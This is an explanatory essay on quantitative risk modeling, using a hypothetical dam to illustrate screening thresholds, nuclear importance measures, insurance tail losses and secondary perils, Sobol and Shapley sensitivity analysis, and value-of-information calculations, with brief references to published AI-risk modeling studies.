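These thresholds apply to scenarios and events already in the model, whereas screening cut-offs determine what enters it. The American Nuclear Society lists a later edition, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), but the 2009 edition remains in use. In a recent review, NRC staff accepted a reactor designer's self-assessment against the 2009 edition.

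For accident sequences, the 95% rule limits how much the scenarios it doesn't select can add up to, much like the cap on omitted scenarios. A 1% rule can't do this. At the dam, the three scenarios that pass the 1% test make up only 92% of the total, so the engineer has to add six of the sixteen small scenarios to reach 95%. The 95% rule also still selects a large scenario after someone splits it into small pieces. The 72 pieces of "floods over the top" all fail the 1% test, but they are still among the sequences that make up 95%.

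The rule is less helpful for choosing among the small scenarios. Each of the sixteen contributes 0.5%, so the model provides no basis for picking one set of six over another. The engineer would do better to include all sixteen or to group them by shared cause.

The percentages refer to the total for one hazard group, such as earthquakes or internal fires, so the choice of group can change which scenarios are significant. If the dam's "other" entry were its own hazard group, its total would be 10. The blocked spillway would contribute 20% and each of the small scenarios 5%, so all seventeen would be significant. By this definition, even a plant with almost no fire risk has significant fire sequences. They are the ones to examine to understand the fire risk, though they may add little to the plant's total risk.

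A basic event exactly at both limits, with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005 and a risk achievement worth of 2, has a probability of 1 in 201. More reliable components tend to reach the limit for risk achievement worth first, and less reliable ones the limit for Fussell-Vesely importance. The gate exceeds both. The sixteen small scenarios each contribute 0.005 of the total, so an event that causes only one of them is exactly at the Fussell-Vesely limit, and rounding could determine whether it exceeds the limit.

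The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the NRC, called the definition of what is important "somewhat arbitrary" in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) and pointed out that the thresholds varied between applications. In one version, a component was highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2. It also qualified if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1 or its risk achievement worth was above 100. An event with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.03 and a risk achievement worth of 1.5 would not be highly significant under that version, but it would be significant under the 2009 standard, which requires an event to exceed only one of the limits of 0.005 and 2. The Committee said that nobody knew how such choices related to the frequency of core damage.

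The Committee also warned that a group of components can matter even when none of its members does individually, and that gaps in a model distort every measure calculated from it. If the dam model left out earthquakes, the total would be 70 and the gate's Fussell-Vesely importance would rise from 2% to almost 3%, even though the gate itself hadn't changed. The Committee therefore preferred to calculate a decision's effect on the total directly where possible. Otherwise, it wanted the final judgement made by an expert panel that knew the method's limits and had seen the results of alternative methods.

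I think this is the right way to treat the thresholds for promotion too.

 A scenario that exceeds one of them deserves a closer look, but a scenario at 0.9% isn't meaningfully different from one at 1.1%.

### When the total is very low

Relative measures can be misleading in very safe systems. Suppose a second dam is a hundred times safer than the first, with one failure per 100,000 years, and a blocked spillway again causes 2% of failures. The importance measures could be identical at both dams, but a blocked spillway would destroy the safer one only once in five million years.

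NuScale Power, which designs small modular reactors, raised this problem with the NRC. Its *Risk Significance Determination* (2016) estimates a core damage frequency of about one in 10 million a year for its design, compared with roughly one in 100,000 for operating reactors. Under the usual rule, a component with a risk achievement worth of 2 would be significant, because its failure would double the core damage frequency. But the doubled frequency would be only one in 5 million a year, a fiftieth of the normal frequency at an operating reactor.

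NuScale proposed thresholds based mainly on absolute frequencies. A component is a candidate for significance if its failure would raise the core damage frequency to at least three in a million a year. For a whole system, the threshold is one in 100,000 a year. Given NuScale's low baseline frequency, these thresholds correspond to risk achievement worths of about 30 and 100.

NuScale also kept a relative test, so that anything with an unusually large share of the risk would get attention however low the total was. It reasoned that 0.5% of an operating reactor's risk is the same absolute amount as 50% of its own:

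0.005 × 1/100,000 = 0.5 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/20,000,000 per year

It then lowered the limit to 20%, because it thought 50% might exclude some important contributors. NRC staff agreed that the usual thresholds would not suit a reactor with such a low total, and accepted the method. NuScale's application for a newer design also refers to the method, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, which covers the application as revised in April 2025.

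Absolute thresholds rely on the low total being right. A total can be low because the system is safe or because the model is missing something, as happened with the early Space Shuttle estimates. NuScale set its component limit about three times lower than one in 100,000 to allow for uncertainty, but that margin is small if the model has left out a major cause.

Whether a minor scenario deserves a central place depends on what the model is for. Someone dividing a budget among many dams should care about absolute frequencies, and can ignore a scenario that contributes 2% of the total at a very safe dam. But anyone who has to defend the estimate for that dam still needs to know which scenarios contribute to it.

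### Average losses and extreme losses

So far, we have assumed that every dam failure does the same damage. Now assume that a failure caused by a blocked spillway kills 100 people, because there is no time to warn the valley, and that every other failure kills 10. In 100,000 years, the blocked spillway causes 2 × 100 = 200 deaths and everything else causes 98 × 10 = 980. The scenario accounts for 2% of the failures, 17% of the deaths, and all of the disasters that kill 100 people or more.

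Nuclear analysts meet the same difference when they calculate both the frequency of core damage and the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity. In some accidents, such as a burst steam generator tube, radioactive material can bypass the containment building. Suppose a sequence of this kind accounts for 0.5% of core damage but always causes a large early release, while only 2% of other core damage does. It then accounts for

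0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02 × 99.5) ≈ 20%

of the releases. It would fail the 1% test on one total and pass it easily on the other. The 2009 standard applies the same percentages to both totals, which gives such a sequence two chances to qualify.

One of the two totals insurers use is the average annual loss, the average amount an insurer would pay per year over a very long period if conditions stayed the same. Kaplan and Garrick rejected this expected loss as a definition of risk.

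The one-in-200-year loss is the amount an insurer has a 0.5% chance of losing more than in any one year. The chance of exceeding it at least once in 30 years is about 14%. Insurers use the average annual loss mainly to set prices, and the one-in-200-year loss to decide how much capital they need to survive a terrible year.

The two can turn out very differently. For example, a hypothetical insurer pays for 100 hailstorms a year, at an average of $0.5 million each, and has a 1% chance each year of a hurricane that costs it $2 billion.

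| | Average annual loss | One-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hail | $50 million | $50 million |
| Hurricane | $20 million | $2,000 million |
| Total | $70 million | $2,050 million |

Hail makes up 71% of the average annual loss but about 2% of the loss in the worst 0.5% of years. The hurricane strikes in 1% of years, so those worst years are all hurricane years, and hail adds roughly its usual amount to them.

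Hail contributes so little to the extreme because the variations in many small, independent losses tend to cancel out. If the cost of each of the 100 storms has a standard deviation of $0.5 million, the yearly total has a standard deviation of only √100 × $0.5 million = $5 million. Even in the worst year in 200, hail alone would cost a little under $65 million. A year of hail as expensive as the hurricane is practically impossible because it would take a great many unusually costly storms, whereas the hurricane loss takes only one event.

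Contributions to an extreme loss also don't simply add up. A modeler might replace the hurricane with two independent disasters, a less likely hurricane and an earthquake, each with a 0.4% chance per year and a cost of $2 billion. The chance of at least one is about 0.8%, so the one-in-200-year loss is still around $2 billion. But if the modeler removes either disaster, the remaining 0.4% chance is below the 0.5% line, and the one-in-200-year loss falls to the cost of a bad year for hail. Each disaster therefore appears to account for nearly the whole extreme loss, although each would appear to contribute nothing if the insurer modeled them separately.

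A modeler can avoid most of this by averaging the losses in the worst 0.5% of years instead of using the loss at the boundary. In the same example without hail, removing one of the two disasters lowers that average from $2 billion to $1.6 billion. The average is a more sensible basis for deciding which scenarios to promote, because a small change in frequency can't make a scenario's importance vanish.

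### The rise of secondary perils

Insurers have faced a version of this problem for decades. They divide natural hazards into primary and secondary perils. Swiss Re (2026), a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), counts earthquakes, tropical cyclones and European winter storms as primary. Its secondary perils include wildfires, floods, droughts, winter storms outside Europe, severe convective storms (thunderstorms with hail and damaging winds) and all other natural catastrophe perils that are not primary, so the category is in effect a residual one.

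Carbon Brief describes secondary perils as more frequent but typically less damaging. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, the primary peril once defined the limits of a catastrophe, while secondary perils contributed to extreme losses more sporadically and with less certainty. It makes sense that secondary perils received less modeling effort when insurers wanted models mainly to protect themselves from ruin, since a large insurer will survive a hailstorm that wrecks thousands of roofs.

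Losses from secondary perils are now hard to treat as minor. *Natural catastrophes in 2025*, by Haegeli, Grollimund and colleagues (2026) at Swiss Re, attributes a record 92% of the year's $107 billion in insured losses to these perils. Wildfires and severe convective storms made up nearly all of that share. The Insurance Journal (2026) reports Swiss Re's figures of $40 billion for the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 and $51 billion for severe convective storms. Swiss Re attributes 88% of all insured losses to wildfires, convective storms and floods together, which leaves only about $3 billion for floods.

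The 92% exaggerates the change, though. As Ghetu (2026), in *Wildfires, storms, floods contribute to record 92% of global insured losses*, notes, no major hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025. Carbon Brief gives an average secondary share of 56% for 2015 to 2024, and S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* gives average insured losses of $127 billion a year for the same decade. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives a rough comparison:

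| | 2015–2024 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary perils | $71 billion | $98 billion |
| Primary perils | $56 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $127 billion | $107 billion |

Losses from secondary perils rose by about $27 billion, but losses from primary perils fell by about $47 billion. If primary perils had cost their usual $56 billion in 2025, the secondary share would have been about 64%. The ten-year average share was already above half, so a modeler who wanted to estimate average losses had good reason to give wildfires and convective storms detailed branches long before the record year.

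The long-term trend implied losses of $140 billion in 2025. Actual losses were lower, which Haegeli and colleagues attribute to favourable variability rather than lower risk. If losses in 2026 follow the trend, they will be $148 billion. Other estimates of a normal year are lower. S&P Global Ratings found that a sample of reinsurers had budgeted about $21 billion for natural catastrophes in 2026, which it equates to about $105 billion for the whole industry. The gap between the two estimates is more than $40 billion, which exceeds the cost of the Los Angeles fires.

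PreventionWeb's *Wildfires, storms, floods contribute to record 92% of global insured losses* reports that Swiss Re models insured losses of $320 billion in a peak-loss scenario for 2026. All the secondary perils of 2025 together cost less than a third of that. Convective storms would have to be several times worse than in any recent year to close the gap, whereas one hurricane or earthquake in a densely built area could close much of it.

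Wildfires fit the pattern less well than hail. A hot, dry season raises the risk of many fires at the same time, so their costs don't average out in the same way, and a single outbreak can cost $40 billion, as the Los Angeles fires did. Wildfires also account for a growing share of insured losses. Swiss Re estimates that insured wildfire losses grow by 12% a year, while Ghetu reports 5–7% for insured losses overall. If wildfire losses kept growing at 12% and overall losses at 6%, the wildfire share would double in about 13 years.

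Carrier Management argues that the label "secondary" may no longer fit perils such as convective storms and floods, because in some regions convective storms or floods now cost as much in a year as hurricanes, or more. It also points out that one event can set off several perils, as when heavy rain causes both floods and landslides, and a model that treats each peril separately can miss the combined loss. In Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), the catastrophe risk analyst Keerthy Mohandas calls losses from these perils comparable to those from traditional peak risks.

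The case for keeping the label is that it has always reflected the size of single events as well as yearly totals. A typical hailstorm still causes much smaller losses than a major hurricane, and an insurer has to know the difference to work out how much capital it needs. The 92% figure doesn't refute this, because it is a total for a year of storms and fires in which few hurricanes struck.

Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different totals. Calling hail "secondary" is fair in a model of the one-in-200-year loss but misleading in a model of the average loss. The label fits wildfire poorly in both models. An insurer that uses one model for both purposes should give a peril its own branch if it contributes heavily to either total, whether or not it is called secondary.

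## How far uncertainty about the scenario moves the estimate

A scenario's estimated contribution depends on a single figure for each input, such as the 1% chance that the dam's backup gate fails. If nobody has tested the gate in a storm, the true chance might be 0.1% or 10%, and the total would change with it. A scenario can therefore contribute little to the total and still cause most of the uncertainty about it. Analysts measure this effect with sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain inputs over their plausible ranges to see how much the total changes.

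Suppose the engineer gives the gate's failure probability a median of 1% and a 90% range of 0.1% to 10%, leaving a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The range extends by a factor of ten on each side of the median, which suits a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The engineer knows more about floods because the river records are long, and so gives "floods over the top" a 90% range of 55 to 65 failures per 100,000 years.

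### Tornado charts

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their best guesses. If g is the gate's failure probability, the dam's total is 98 + 200g.

| Input | Low value | High value | Total, in failures per 100,000 years | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's failure probability | 0.1% | 10% | 98.2 to 118 | 19.8 |
| Floods over the top | 55 | 65 | 95 to 105 | 10 |

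Analysts usually draw the swings as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado. The gate's bar is twice as long as the flood's, although floods cause 30 times as many failures in the best-guess model. The gate's bar extends 18 above the original total of 100 but only 1.8 below it.

A bar is long if the total responds strongly to the input, if the input's range is wide, or both. The gate's Birnbaum importance of 200 measures the response, and multiplying it by the width of the range gives the swing:

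200 × (0.10 − 0.001) = 19.8

Importance measures ignore how uncertain an event's probability is, because they treat the event as certain or impossible, however implausible that is. A tornado chart includes this uncertainty, but its bars are comparable only if all the ranges are defined the same way. Using a 90% range for one input and a worst case for another would make the second look more influential than it is.

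### Why a median can hide a scenario

The gate's wide range also affects its scenario's contribution. Half of the plausible values are below 1%, but those above it extend much further and pull up the average. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The gate's range gives σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40, so the mean is about 2.7%. About one in 2,000 values from this distribution would be above 100%, which is impossible for a probability, but counting those as 100% lowers the mean only to 2.6%.

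The mean is the right estimate of the chance that the gate fails at the next blockage, because it averages over every value the failure probability might have. Using it raises the estimate for the blocked spillway from 2 failures per 100,000 years to 5.3, and the spillway's share of the total from 2% to about 5%. About 40% of the mean comes from the 5% chance that the failure probability is above one in ten.

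A residual category built from medians can be wrong by more. If the dam's sixteen small scenarios each have a median of 0.5 failures and are as uncertain as the gate, their means are about 1.3 each. Together they cause about 21 failures on average, instead of the 8 you get by adding the medians.

A similar effect helped make AI appear to reduce risk in some of the cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Barrett and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, who estimated how current AI would change each attack. For espionage by top nation states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm was lower with AI than without it. The researchers think this happened because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers and often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had. Cutting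 off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the middle of the range stays the same.

### Two gates that only matter together

One-at-a-time analysis can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the owner adds a second backup gate, and either gate alone can release the water. Each gate is either sound and always opens, or seized and never opens. The engineer gives each gate an independent 10% chance of being seized, and the best guess is that both are sound.

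The total is 98 if both gates are sound or if only one has seized, whichever it is, so neither gate gets a bar on the tornado chart. But if both have seized, every blockage destroys the dam and the total is 298. Sáo, Maciel and Eleutério (2026) modeled a breach in a dam that holds mining waste. In *Metamodel-based methodology for uncertainty propagation and global sensitivity analysis*, they criticize one-at-a-time analysis for this kind of weakness, since its results are local and depend on the analyst's starting values.

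Morris screening is a cheap improvement that repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. At each point x, the analyst changes input i by a step Δ and calculates its elementary effect on the model's result f:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₚ) − f(x)] / Δ

The analyst then calculates the average size and spread of these effects. A large average means the input matters, while a large spread means that its effect depends on the other inputs or on its own starting value. In the dam example, changing the first gate from sound to seized adds no failures when the second gate is sound and 200 when the second gate has seized. If the second gate is sound in half the starting points and seized in the other half, the average and standard deviation are both 100, so the analyst finds the gate that the tornado chart missed.

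Morris screening takes r × (p + 1) model runs for p inputs and r starting points, or 200 runs for nine inputs and 20 starting points. It is good for deciding which inputs to study further, but it doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty each one causes. In this example it gave a seized second gate as much weight as a sound one, although the engineer thinks a sound one is nine times more likely.

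### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods do take account of how likely each value is. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the total among the inputs. If Y is the total, Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ stands for all the others, the two main indices are:

| Index | Formula | Question it answers |
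|---|---|---|
| First-order | Sᵢ = Var(E[Y given Xᵢ]) / Var(Y) | If we learned this input exactly, what share of the variance would we expect to remove? |
| Total-effect | Tᵢ = E[Var(Y given X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y) | If we learned everything except this input, what share would we expect to remain? |

With the two gates, there is a 1% chance of 200 extra failures, so the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 200² = 396. If the engineer learns that the first gate is sound, the total is certainly 98. If it has seized, the expected total is 118, because there is still a 10% chance that the second gate has also seized. The variance of the expected total across these two cases is 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36, which gives a first-order index of 36 / 396, or about 9%.

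For the total-effect index, the engineer learns the state of the second gate instead. If it is sound, no uncertainty is left. In the 10% of cases where it has seized, uncertainty about the first gate still leaves a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 200² = 3,600. The average remaining variance is therefore 360, about 91% of the original 396.

Each gate has a first-order index of 9% and a total-effect index of 91%. The difference is the interaction between the gates, which both total-effect indices include, so they add up to more than 100%. The first-order indices leave it out and add up to only 18%, so someone who ranked inputs by first-order index alone might drop both gates.

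In the original model with one gate, the failures from floods and blockages add together without interacting, so the two indices are equal for each. The gate accounts for about 93% of the variance and floods for 7%, if the flood estimate follows a bell curve and gate values above 100% count as 100%. Without that cap, the one gate value in 2,000 that exceeds 100% would raise the gate's variance by about a third. Variance depends heavily on rare extremes, so an analyst should check how the model treats them.

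The main drawback of Sobol indices is the number of model runs they need. A full set takes N × (p + 2) runs, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), where N is the size of the random sample and p is the number of inputs. Nine inputs and a sample of 10,000 would need 110,000 runs. The dam's one-line formula can easily be run that many times, but a detailed flood simulation can take far too long. Sáo and colleagues ran their simulation only 500 times. They trained a fast statistical approximation of it on half the results, checked the approximation against the other half, and then used it for the sensitivity analysis.

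Shapley values, which come from game theory, can split the interaction among the inputs. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one by one, credits each with the variance it removes at its turn, and averages over every possible order. Whichever gate the engineer learns about first removes 9%, and the other removes the remaining 91%, so each averages 50%. The shares always add up to 100%, which makes them easy to present. But nine inputs have 362,880 possible orders, so analysts usually have to estimate the average.

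*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses Shapley values to divide the change in risk when attackers have AI among four factors. The models multiply the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage, so on a logarithmic scale each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it grows. If AI doubled the attempts, quadrupled the chance of success and left the other factors unchanged, the shares of those two would be one-third and two-thirds. The factor with the largest share varied across the nine models, but it was never attempts per attacker. To measure the influence of uncertainty in each factor, the study uses Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total risk shifts once that factor is known. All four factors had a similar influence.

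### When inputs move together

Sobol indices have a clear meaning only when the inputs are independent. Suppose the same contractor maintains both of the dam's backup gates, so that either both work or both have seized. The chance that both have seized rises from 1% to 10%, and the expected total rises from 100 to 118, even though neither gate has become less reliable.

The indices also stop making sense. Learning about either gate now removes all the uncertainty, so each has a first-order index of 100%. But once the engineer knows about one gate, the other adds no uncertainty, so both total-effect indices are zero. An analyst who dropped inputs with a total effect of zero would drop both gates, even though they cause all the uncertainty. Shapley values still attribute 50% of the uncertainty to each gate.

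Treating related inputs as independent can also make an important one seem unimportant. Sáo and colleagues found that the concentration of solids in the mining waste had a negligible effect on the depth of the flow. In their model, concentration varies separately from the waste's viscosity and yield stress (the force needed to make it flow). They note that concentration might matter more in a model where those properties depend on it.

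Models of AI risk have similar gaps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that simpler cyber risk models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although an attack that works more often would probably attract more attackers. If the two rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the number of successful attacks.

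### A dam breach and an intelligence explosion

The breach model has nine uncertain inputs, six for the shape and timing of the breach and three for the waste. Because data were scarce, Sáo and colleagues treated every value within each input's range as equally likely. The maximum depth of the flow depended mostly on how low the breach cut, how wide it was, how long it took to form and the yield stress of the waste. The other five inputs had little effect.

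The ranking of inputs changed with the location and the output being predicted. Breach inputs mattered most near the dam, and yield stress mattered most far downstream. The time the breach took to form had the most influence on when the flow arrived. A modeler who wants to protect a distant town might therefore give a central place to different scenarios than one who plans evacuations just below the dam. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) applies a similar idea to a standard river model by calculating separate sensitivities for cases with and without a flood.

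*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a fuller numerical ranking. It models whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep progress accelerating, even with fixed computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. The model gives a yes-or-no result and doesn't estimate any harm that might follow.

Acceleration requires two conditions. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough, and it has to take over new research tasks fast enough. In each case, "fast enough" depends on how quickly research effort has grown, because new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times and calculated first-order Sobol indices:

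| Input | Best guess | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| How research time is spread over long tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| How easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Share of longer AI tasks due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
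| Growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year. Acceleration occurred in 49% of the draws, a figure that Tadepalli says is not a probability. When the draws are ranked by efficiency growth, acceleration occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

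Learning all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove only 24% of the variance. The total-effect index for efficiency growth is therefore 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, of which 0.45 is its own effect and 0.31 comes from interactions with other inputs. The interactions are large because the answer is yes only if both conditions hold, so changing one input often makes no difference unless another changes too.

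The last input has an index close to zero because its range is fairly narrow and most values in it are high enough to meet the second condition. But if the tasks AI can do stopped getting longer, that condition would fail and the model would never produce acceleration. A low index is a reason to stop refining an input's estimate, but the model may still need the input.

Setting every input to its best guess also gives a result well above the median. Growth in AI's capabilities is then 3.45 times what the second condition requires, while the median across the draws is 2.01 times, because the ranges for two of the inputs extend much further below the best guess than above it.

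### Whoever sets the range sets the ranking

The strongest reason to distrust influence as a test for promotion is that a wide range may reflect ignorance rather than danger. The gate might be in excellent condition and have a wide range only because it lacks an inspection report. An analyst who knows nothing about an obscure scenario could give it a range wide enough to put it at the top of the chart.

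The ranking of the dam's scenarios depends on how uncertain the engineer is about the gate's failure probability, even if the median stays at 1%. If the engineer narrows the 90% range to between 0.33% and 3%, the gate moves the total only from 98.7 to 104. That swing of 5.3 is about half that of the floods, and the gate's share of the variance drops from 93% to about 28%. If the engineer widens the range to between 0.033% and 30%, the gate's mean failure probability rises to about 6%, and the blocked spillway causes 11% of the expected failures.

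Published rankings also depend on the range chosen for each input. Efficiency growth ranks first in Tadepalli's model partly because its range is wide, but the range could reasonably be wider still. It combines four estimates, three of them between 0.92 and 1.17 and the fourth only 0.09, far below the bottom of the range. The width is based on the average of the four sources' margins of error and leaves out the disagreement between them. The lowest estimate has a weight of one sixth, and if a sixth of the draws used it, acceleration would be practically impossible in those draws. For research staff, which ranks second, the top of the range comes from an alternative way of counting research inputs, and the bottom is its mirror image on a logarithmic scale.

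One reply is that ignorance is part of the risk. An engineer who can't rule out a 10% failure rate should expect more failures than one who can, and the higher mean reflects that. This argument works if the range expresses what the engineer believes, but if the engineer set the range by multiplying and dividing an estimate by ten out of habit, the extra expected failures come from the habit.

A better reply is that a scenario's influence shows where the estimate is fragile. The gate's long bar shows that the total of 100 depends heavily on the figure assumed for the gate, though it doesn't prove that the dam is in danger. This dependence is a good reason to show the gate separately, even if no one can narrow its range. The engineer can also ask several people to give ranges independently and repeat the analysis with each set. If the gate stays near the top, its position doesn't depend on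 one person's caution.

Ranges that are too narrow do more harm than ranges that are too wide, because nothing in the chart draws attention to them. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges cover only uncertainty about average values, so they probably understate the total uncertainty where losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are fairly common. They recommend modeling tail risks separately.

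There doesn't seem to be an accepted cut-off for influence like the 0.005 that nuclear engineers use for Fussell-Vesely importance. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) defines an input as noninfluential if its total-effect index is "close to zero", without giving a number. Some analysts use 0.01 or 0.05 as a rule of thumb. Others add a dummy input that the model never uses and ignore any real input whose estimated index is no higher than the dummy's.

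A universal cut-off for the index would have limited value, because the index is a share of the variance, which may itself be small. Sáo and colleagues found high indices for yield stress far downstream, where it changed the maximum depth comparatively little. To decide whether to promote a scenario, it is more useful to recalculate its contribution at both ends of its range. The blocked spillway causes a negligible 0.2% of the dam's failures if the gate's failure probability is 0.1%, but 17% if it is 10%, which would make it the third-largest cause.

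## Whether learning about the scenario would change a belief or a decision

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the dam's total depends on the backup gate. An engineer with a limited budget also needs to know whether anyone could find out more about the gate, and whether the owner would then do anything differently. Value of information is a way to measure both.

The term "value of information" has two meanings. Forecasters often use it for how much they expect an answer to change a probability. Decision analysts use it for how much better off someone can expect to be if they get the answer before deciding. An answer can change a probability a lot without changing any decision.

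### How far an answer would move the estimate

For simplicity, suppose the engineer thinks the gate is either sound and never fails, or worn and fails 10% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it is worn, so its average failure probability is still 1% and the dam's total is still 100 failures per 100,000 years. A test would reveal the gate's condition and change the total to 118 if the gate is worn or 98 if it is sound. For the same money, the engineer could order a flood study, which is equally likely to change the total to 95 or 105.

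The possible new totals have to average out to the old one:

0.1 × 118 + 0.9 × 98 = 100

If the engineer expected the test to raise the total on average, the total should already be higher. In their lecture notes *Value of Information*, van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006) give the equivalent rule for an expert who is never wrong. The chance that the expert will predict an event must equal the chance that the event will happen.

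Because the rises and falls cancel out, a useful measure has to ignore their direction. One option is to average the size of the shift:

expected absolute shift = Σ P(result) × |new total − old total|

Another is to square each shift before averaging.

| Measure | Gate test | Flood study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute shift | 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 | 5 |
| Expected squared shift | 0.1 × 18² + 0.9 × 2² = 36 | 25 |

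The flood study ranks first on the absolute measure because it always moves the total by 5, while the test usually moves it by only 2. Squaring puts the test first because it gives extra weight to the test's rare but large shift. The squared measure is also the numerator of the first-order Sobol index, so a variance-based ranking already favours inputs that could produce a large shift. Either measure is acceptable, but an analyst who reports only one should explain the choice.

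### How much better the decision would be

Ronald Howard of Stanford introduced the decision sense of the value of information in 1966. *The Value of Information in War* illustrates it with someone who might buy an umbrella on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Without an umbrella, the rain would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss is $50, so a $30 umbrella is worth buying. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy one only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $3, so the forecast is worth up to $27.

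In general, if V is the value of the outcome, a is the action and X is the thing to be learned,

value of learning X = E[maxₐ E(V given a and X)] − maxₐ E(V given a)

The part before the minus sign is the expected result if the owner learns X and then chooses the best action, and the part after it is the expected result if the owner chooses the best action without knowing X. If X is one uncertain input among several, decision analysts call the difference the expected value of partial perfect information. The difference can't be negative, because the owner is free to ignore what they learn.

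Suppose the dam's owner will start repairs only if the total is above 110. The flood study can't change this decision, because 95 and 105 are both below 110. A bad test result would raise the total to 118, so the owner would start repairs.

Suppose each dam failure costs $1 billion, so that one failure per 100,000 years costs an average of $10,000 a year. A repair that makes the gate perfectly reliable costs $120,000 a year, spread over its lifetime. The repair pays for itself if it prevents more than 12 failures per 100,000 years, which it does when the total is above 110.

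| Condition of the gate | Yearly cost without repair | Yearly cost with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (90% likely) | $980,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Worn (10% likely) | $1,180,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Average | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |

Without a test, the owner should leave the gate alone and expect to lose $1,000,000 a year. With one, the owner repairs only a worn gate, and the expected cost is

0.1 × $1,100,000 + 0.9 × $980,000 = $992,000

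The test is therefore worth $8,000 a year, all of it from the one case in ten where the owner makes a different decision. In an investment example from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, the investor already prefers a high-risk stock, so an expert's prediction that the market will rise doesn't change the choice.

Information is worth most when the decision is close, so the test's value also depends on the price of the repair. If a repair cost $20,000 a year, the same amount it would save on average, an owner without a test would have no preference between repairing the gate and leaving it, and the test would be worth $18,000. If a repair cost more than $200,000 a year, it wouldn't be worthwhile even for a worn gate, so the test would be worth nothing.

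Real tests are imperfect. If this one caught only half of worn gates and never failed a sound one, its value would drop to $4,000 a year. Its value would also depend on what the owner was deciding. An owner who was thinking about raising the dam wall might pay for the flood study and skip the gate test.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Calculating the value of information requires a list of possible actions and their costs, which modelers of very large or distant disasters often lack. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore measured how much information would change a belief instead. Its study *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of a distant catastrophe, using human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the test case. The ratings date mostly from 2023 and come from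 very few people, so they are more useful as evidence about the method than about AI risk.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting, for an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of the catastrophe and then named the events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would most change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding the answer.

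Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and 13 of the 75 went on to longer surveys at about 20 minutes each. For every question, the forecasters estimated the chance that the event c would happen and the chance of the catastrophe U if it did. The probability of U without c follows from those answers and their overall estimate. The value of information is then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

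where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the most that anyone with the same starting probability p could learn, which is the value of being told whether U will happen. This maximum is −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). A score of 5% means the question is expected to remove a twentieth of the person's uncertainty.

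Low scores are normal on this scale. The dam has a 0.1% chance of failing next year, and the gate test would score only 0.022% and the flood study 0.016%. Even an engineer who knew the gate's exact condition couldn't predict whether the dam would fail next year, because that also depends on the weather and on chance. The gate test ranks first, as it does on the squared measure.

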